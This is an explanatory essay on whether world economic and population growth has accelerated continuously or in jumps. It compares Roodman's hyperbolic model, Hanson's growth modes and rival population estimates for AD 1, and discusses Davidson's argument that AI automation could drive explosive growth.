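The table below compares recent growth with a smooth curve that starts from GWP in 2019 and reaches infinity in 2047. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are from *World Economic Outlook, October 2025*, by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Those for 2026 and 2027 are the IMF's July 2026 forecasts, as the market-news service Newsquawk reported them.

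| Year | Growth on the 2047 curve | IMF figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 8.4% | 3.2% (projection) |
| 2026 | 8.8% | 3.0% (forecast) |
| 2027 | 9.2% | 3.4% (forecast) |

On the curve, GWP grows by 68% between 2019 and 2026. If it had kept growing at 3.6% a year, it would have risen by 28%, and growth in the past three years has been slower than 3.6%. The shortfall extends the run of low values that began in 1990. It doesn't refute the model, because the model allows for large shocks. A rough calculation from the fitted values gives about a one-in-six chance of a shortfall this big.

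The shortfall in growth makes the projected date of infinite output much later. Without shocks, and ignoring the tiny δ, the time left until infinity is 1 / (B × growth rate). With a B of 0.552, that is about 26 years at 7% growth. At the 3% that the IMF forecasts for 2026, it is 60 years, which would put infinity in about 2086. So even someone who accepts hyperbolic growth and Roodman's B can get a date decades after 2047 by starting from the world's actual growth rate.

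### How Roodman and Davidson used the result

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation stops being accurate at some point before output becomes infinite, and that the economy is less stable than standard growth models suggest. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output took off as before, then collapsed to almost nothing when the resources ran out. He concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, "the most plausible channel being AI", but he thinks a collapse is also possible.

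Roodman did this work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated the chance of developing AI that makes GWP grow by 20% to 30% a year at 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examined whether economic history ruled this out. Davidson used Roodman's model to forecast the first year of explosive growth, in which GWP would grow by 30%. The median forecast was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

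Davidson did not adopt that probability. His main objection was that such models assume that more output leads to more people. In the richer countries this stopped being true around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Without that link, growth should stop accelerating, and since 1900 income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year. He was also unsure that the model explained growth before 1900, because most papers on long-run growth favour a one-off transition and he considered the ancient data too uncertain to show which account is right.

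His own estimate, in the shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), was at least a 10% chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century. He combined a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough with a more than one-third chance that explosive growth then follows. Neither number comes from extrapolating GWP. He also gave at least a 25% chance that growth slows so much by 2100 that the economy takes about 50 years to double.

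### The argument from automation

Davidson takes explosive growth seriously mainly because of a theory that AI could restore the feedback loop in Kremer's model. In that model, more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. The loop broke once rising incomes stopped leading people to have more children. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and other workers, society could spend extra output on building more AI systems, whose ideas would raise output further.

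The argument can start from standard models of growth since 1900, so it needs no ancient data. In these models, machines need people to use them. With the exponent of 0.3 for capital that Roodman uses in his examples, doubling the number of machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 23%. If the machines include AI that can do every job, doubling them doubles output. Capital then grows at a rate of:

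v × A − d

Here v is the share of output that people invest, A is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year, and d is the rate at which capital wears out. If v is 25%, d is 3% and A is 33 cents, capital and output grow by a little over 5% a year. For growth to reach 30%, A would have to quadruple to $1.32. So in this example, replacing workers is not enough to produce explosive growth without better technology. But a growing number of AI researchers would keep improving technology, which would raise A and make growth accelerate.

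Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, built on Davidson's analysis and took the same approach. They suggest that AI could "rekindle the increasing returns dynamics" behind the past acceleration of growth. They appeal to history here, but the mechanism would work the same way whether the world had 4 million or 8 million people in 10,000 BC.

The IMF's current forecasts use neither the long-run extrapolation nor this mechanism. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) treats AI as a source of demand that helps countries in the technology supply chain. With growth forecasts of 3.0% and 3.4%, the IMF does not expect explosive growth by 2027, but these forecasts are of little use for predicting what would happen if AI could replace most workers.

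The main objection to the automation argument is that some essential tasks may still need people. Suppose AI does 90% of all work at almost no cost, and the other 10% needs humans and has to grow in step with everything else. If everyone moved into the remaining tasks, output could rise tenfold, which would take about nine years at 30% a year. After that, the supply of human labour would limit growth again. Davidson accepts that people could become a bottleneck in this way. He thinks the effect of partial automation depends on how important the automated tasks are to output and to research, and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

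## What errors in the early figures do to the case for acceleration

Whether population growth was already speeding up before 1500 depends mostly on one number, the world total for AD 1. In the Atlas, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, an average of 0.037% a year. It then rises to 425 million by 1500, an average of 0.061% a year.

If the true total for AD 1 was higher than McEvedy and Jones's estimate, growth was faster before that date and slower after it. Raising that one figure by 36%, to about 230 million, makes both rates 0.041% a year and removes the acceleration. At 300 million, growth slows from 0.043% to 0.023% a year.

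The total for 10,000 BC is much more uncertain but matters less. If the true population was ten times the Atlas's figure, growth before AD 1 averaged 0.014% a year. If it was a tenth of that figure, growth averaged 0.0605%, still just below the later rate. An error at 10,000 BC affects only the earlier rate, which is averaged over 10,000 years, while an error at AD 1 also affects the later rate, which is averaged over only 1,500. The same percentage error therefore changes the gap between the rates nearly eight times as much at AD 1.

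### Rival totals for AD 1

The U.S. Census Bureau lists the main published estimates of world population. They range from 170 million to 400 million for AD 1, where the Atlas gives the lowest figure, but only from 425 million to 540 million for 1500.

The table below repeats the calculation with three rival series. The series by the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben starts in 400 BC and the United Nations series in AD 1, so neither has a figure for 10,000 BC. The last column therefore shows the population in 10,000 BC that would make growth equally fast before and after AD 1. Growth sped up only if the real population was larger.

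| Series | AD 1 (millions) | 1500 (millions) | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 | Break-even population in 10,000 BC (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 170 | 425 | 0.061% | 0.4 |
| Biraben | 255 | 460 | 0.039% | 5 |
| United Nations, 1999 | 300 | 500 | 0.034% | 10 |
| Durand (midpoints) | 300 | 490 | 0.033% | 11 |

According to McEvedy and Jones, Durand cited three estimates for the population in 10,000 BC, with lower limits of 1, 2 and 5 million and a shared upper limit of 10 million. For any starting population in that range, growth speeds up on the Atlas's figures and slows down on Durand's midpoints. On the United Nations figures, it slows down or, at the very top of the range, stays the same. On Biraben's figures, it could speed up or slow down, although his series also has population growing by 0.11% a year from 400 BC to AD 1, almost three times as fast as over the next 1,500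 years. Durand's full ranges, 270 to 330 million for AD 1 and 440 to 540 million for 1500, are wide enough to allow some acceleration too.

HYDE differs from the Atlas at an earlier point. *Estimates of historical world population* gives HYDE's 2010 totals as 2 million in 10,000 BC and 18 million in 5000 BC. That is growth of 0.044% a year, ten times the Atlas's rate for the same period. Growth from 18 million to the Atlas's 170 million in AD 1 would be almost the same, at 0.045% a year, so the Atlas's upturn around 5000 BC would disappear. Toby Newberry, who wrote the survey of datasets for What We Owe the Future, calls HYDE's 2017 edition essentially identical to the Atlas. That can't be true of the 2010 edition's earliest totals. If HYDE's totals for AD 1 and 1500 do match the Atlas's, HYDE also shows growth speeding up after AD 1, from 0.044% to 0.061% a year, which is a smaller increase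 than the Atlas shows.

### Why counting sources doesn't settle it

Most of the rival estimates for AD 1 are well above 170 million, but they are not independent. Where they agree, it is mainly because their compilers drew on one another's work. Newberry found that compilers usually make small changes to earlier estimates, so fairly recent series contain figures that are 40 to 100 years old. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on the historian Russell's 1948 work. Biraben wrote that his team collated published figures for each country, then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". Newberry could not find out where the United Nations got its figures for dates before 1950. Our World in Data's *Population* (2024), where many readers now find these numbers, relies on HYDE for dates before 1800.

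McEvedy and Jones knew that their total for AD 1 fell outside the range Durand considered reasonable. They defended it mainly by citing their study of the Roman world, where they thought the case against higher figures was very strong. But they gave the whole Roman Empire only 46 million people at its peak in AD 200. Even doubling that figure would raise the world total for AD 1 to no more than about 216 million, still below the break-even point. The choice between 170 million and 300 million therefore depends largely on Asia, especially India, where no ancient count survives.

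McEvedy and Jones also argued that their figure of 170 million for AD 1 fits an exponentially rising curve better than the usual 300 million for both AD 1 and AD 1000. They suspected that Deevey had got his even lower figure of 133 million from his graph in much the same way. But exponential growth from 10,000 BC to 1500 would give 230 million in AD 1.

### The peak in the first millennium BC

Even if the Atlas is right about AD 1, its figures don't show a steady acceleration. Growth peaked at 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BC and stopped between AD 200 and 400. From 500 BC to AD 1000 it averaged 0.065% a year, less than half the earlier peak, although the population was larger throughout.

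The size of the acceleration implies a value for the exponent B. If B were 1, growth between AD 1 and 1500 would be about 13 times as fast as in the previous 10,000 years. If B were 0.5, it would be about four times as fast. In the Atlas it is 1.6 times as fast, which implies a B of about 0.15. If the population in AD 1 were 230 million, B would be 0.

### Garfinkel's regressions

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made the main case against a long hyperbolic trend. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in the Atlas. Then, assuming the figures were accurate, he estimated B from the population series up to 1700. The confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were compatible with exponential growth but not with Kremer's B of 1. When he added later dates one at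 a time, B did not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750.

When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, B was significantly above 0 in most of the samples. But that result came mostly from the period between 10,000 and 5000 BC, for which HYDE's growth rate is ten times the Atlas's. Without that period, B was again not significant until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

Garfinkel also showed why a positive B for the whole of history is weak evidence of continuous acceleration. Suppose population had not grown before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year. The growth rate would be zero when population was small and 2% when it was large, so a regression would find a B well above 0. Any series with one large and lasting rise in the growth rate gives this result, whatever caused the rise.

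In the discussion under the essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B is 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0. Ruling out a B of 1 shows only that Kremer was wrong. Garfinkel agreed. His interval allows for slower hyperbolic growth, although Roodman's estimate for population, 0.558, is slightly above the interval's upper end.

Roodman also objected that neither Garfinkel nor most other writers on long-run growth say what kind of errors their models allow. If the errors can be anything, any curve fits the data. Once a modeller specifies the errors, runs of misses in the same direction, like those of Roodman's own model, count against the model. He told Garfinkel that growth may indeed have risen in separate episodes. Garfinkel accepted the criticism about errors too. His regressions used ordinary error terms, which ignore how a plague or war affects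 later growth, so he thought Roodman's method might give a different interval.

Nobody appears to have refitted Roodman's model with Biraben's, Durand's or the United Nations' population totals. De Long's output series, the alternative that Roodman tried, also uses the Atlas after 10,000 BC. A refit would probably still give a positive B, because growth certainly rose during the intervals that end after 1400, and those intervals have more than half the weight in his preferred version. A more useful test would fit both a hyperbolic model and a one-off transition to the same rival series, with stated errors for each, and see which makes the data more probable.

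### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists have evidence that does not depend on the Atlas. They collect radiocarbon dates for charcoal, human remains and other finds from a region, and treat the number of finds from each period as a rough guide to how many people lived there. They then adjust these counts because older remains are more likely to have disappeared.

Garfinkel looked at published graphs of this kind for several regions, without reanalysing the data. Most showed a large burst of growth within a few thousand years, which the archaeologists often attributed to the start of intensive farming. In many regions, population then levelled off or fell. Growth during the bursts was about as fast as world population growth is usually estimated to have been between AD 1 and 1500. This pattern looks more like separate jumps than a steady acceleration, though a local burst is weak evidence about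 the world average.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that a single growth process with large random shocks would produce similar graphs, and that the supposed turning points came at different times in different places. He also doubted that the method works when people change how they live. Farmers may leave more remains per person than hunters, so the start of farming could look like a population boom even if there wasn't one. Garfinkel himself gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were almost useless for choosing between the two views.

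Some radiocarbon results also conflict with the idea that farming first made sustained growth possible. Dates from Wyoming and Colorado imply that the population there grew by about 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. That is slightly more than the Atlas's world average from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and about nine times its rate for 10,000 to 5000 BC. However, people had reached the Americas fairly recently, so they may have had unusual room to grow.

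Newberry concluded in 2023 that archaeology can support estimates for some regions and periods but is too patchy for world totals over many millennia. Genetic evidence gives the effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can fall even as the number of people rises, for example when one group wipes out another and then multiplies. Neither method can yet replace the Atlas's total for AD 1.

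### The periods before and after

Christiano accepted that the total for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which he said was enough to "totally kill any inference about growth rates" between then and 1500. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for acceleration. Growth was also much slower before 10,000 BC than after it, and much faster after 1500 than before.

The first of those comparisons doesn't depend on accurate data. If 1,000 people had multiplied at 0.037% a year for 50,000 years, there would have been more than 100 billion people by the end. Average growth over the hunter-gatherer period must therefore have been much lower, whatever the exact population was in 10,000 BC. This shows that the growth rate rose at some point, but not whether it rose gradually or in a jump when farming began.

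The second comparison is more useful to Christiano because growth kept rising for centuries after 1500, apart from a dip in the seventeenth century. Three fixed growth rates, for hunting, farming and industry, fit this pattern badly. Christiano also considers continuous acceleration the simpler theory, since it doesn't need a separate date and growth rate for each era.

Garfinkel replied that a one-off transition could take several hundred years and would look gradual in world figures because it would reach countries at different times. He also pointed out that potatoes and maize from the Americas helped population grow in Europe and China after 1500, a large, one-time gain that had little to do with how many people were inventing things. He seems right about this. The rise after 1500 is evidence against a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that growth had already been accelerating for thousands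 of years.

### The case for a one-off transition

Garfinkel leans towards a one-off transition mainly because of what economic historians say about the Industrial Revolution. It began in Britain, while China, which had roughly 30 times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. The historian Robert Allen attributes this to conditions particular to Britain, where trade had raised wages and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that used coal to save labour. Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly all energy came from plants, people and animals, which limited how much anyone could produce.

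Christiano replied that a few centuries' difference between Britain and China is small when random shocks can move the date of an industrial revolution by 500 years or so. He thought China would probably have had one eventually. He also argued that the many differences between farming and industrial economies are a reason to expect gradual change, unless something made them all arise together. Garfinkel answered that historians do think many of these differences arose within the same few centuries and helped cause one another, although he admitted that the explanations are never entirely satisfying.

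The economic historian Anton Howes added that every invention gives a limited boost, which fades once everyone who can use it has adopted it. Many such boosts arriving close together can produce a smooth curve for the whole economy. If that is what happened, we can infer little from the shape of the world curve about whether the causes were gradual or sudden.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998) modeled the idea of separate jumps mathematically in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. In the simplest version, world output is the sum of several parts, each growing exponentially at its own constant rate. A new part starts out too small to notice, but because it grows faster than the others, it eventually becomes the largest and largely determines how fast total output grows.

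| Growth mode | Doubling time | Largest part of output from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

This model's average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the model should fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers, a size and a growth rate for each mode. Hanson couldn't find a clear meaning for the third mode, which seems to be there only to make the change from farming to industry gradual. He preferred a version with three modes and a slower transition, in which farming output doubles every 909 years and industrial output every 6.3 years.

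Hanson's data for the farming era come from De Long's output series, which draws on the Atlas. His estimate that the farming mode doubles every 860 or 909 years therefore partly reflects the 1,000-year doubling time that McEvedy and Jones assumed, so the Atlas can't independently support Hanson's theory or Kremer's.

Hanson then asked what another jump like the earlier ones would do. In his preferred version, each new mode had grown more than 100 times as fast as the one before, so another jump of that size would make output double every one to three weeks. Some of his estimated dates for the jump had already passed when he wrote, and others fell in 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. To check the method, he fitted both versions to data up to 1900 and forecast growth over the next century. Output actually rose 37-fold. The four-mode version predicted a 35-fold rise. His preferred version predicted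 a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the transition to industry too late.

Growth since then has been slower than either version of Hanson's model implies. Hanson thought the economy was doubling about every 15 years and, in his preferred version, would speed up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. At the 3% growth the IMF forecasts for 2026, it would double about every 23 years. Roodman's model has also overestimated recent growth.

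### Why another jump remains possible

Growth could accelerate again even if we reject the hyperbolic trend. If it has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, it could jump a third time. Garfinkel said that reasoning from those two jumps alone should give a better than even chance of at least one more, though a lower chance than the hyperbolic trend implies. This estimate has no time limit, and two events are a very small sample.

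Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that if better data ruled out continuous acceleration, the case for explosive growth this century would survive but become somewhat weaker, since there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Davidson argues more cautiously that growth has risen a great deal over history and nobody fully understands why, so it would be overconfident to rule out another rise. This argument works whether the earlier rises were gradual or sudden, but it doesn't indicate when another might come.
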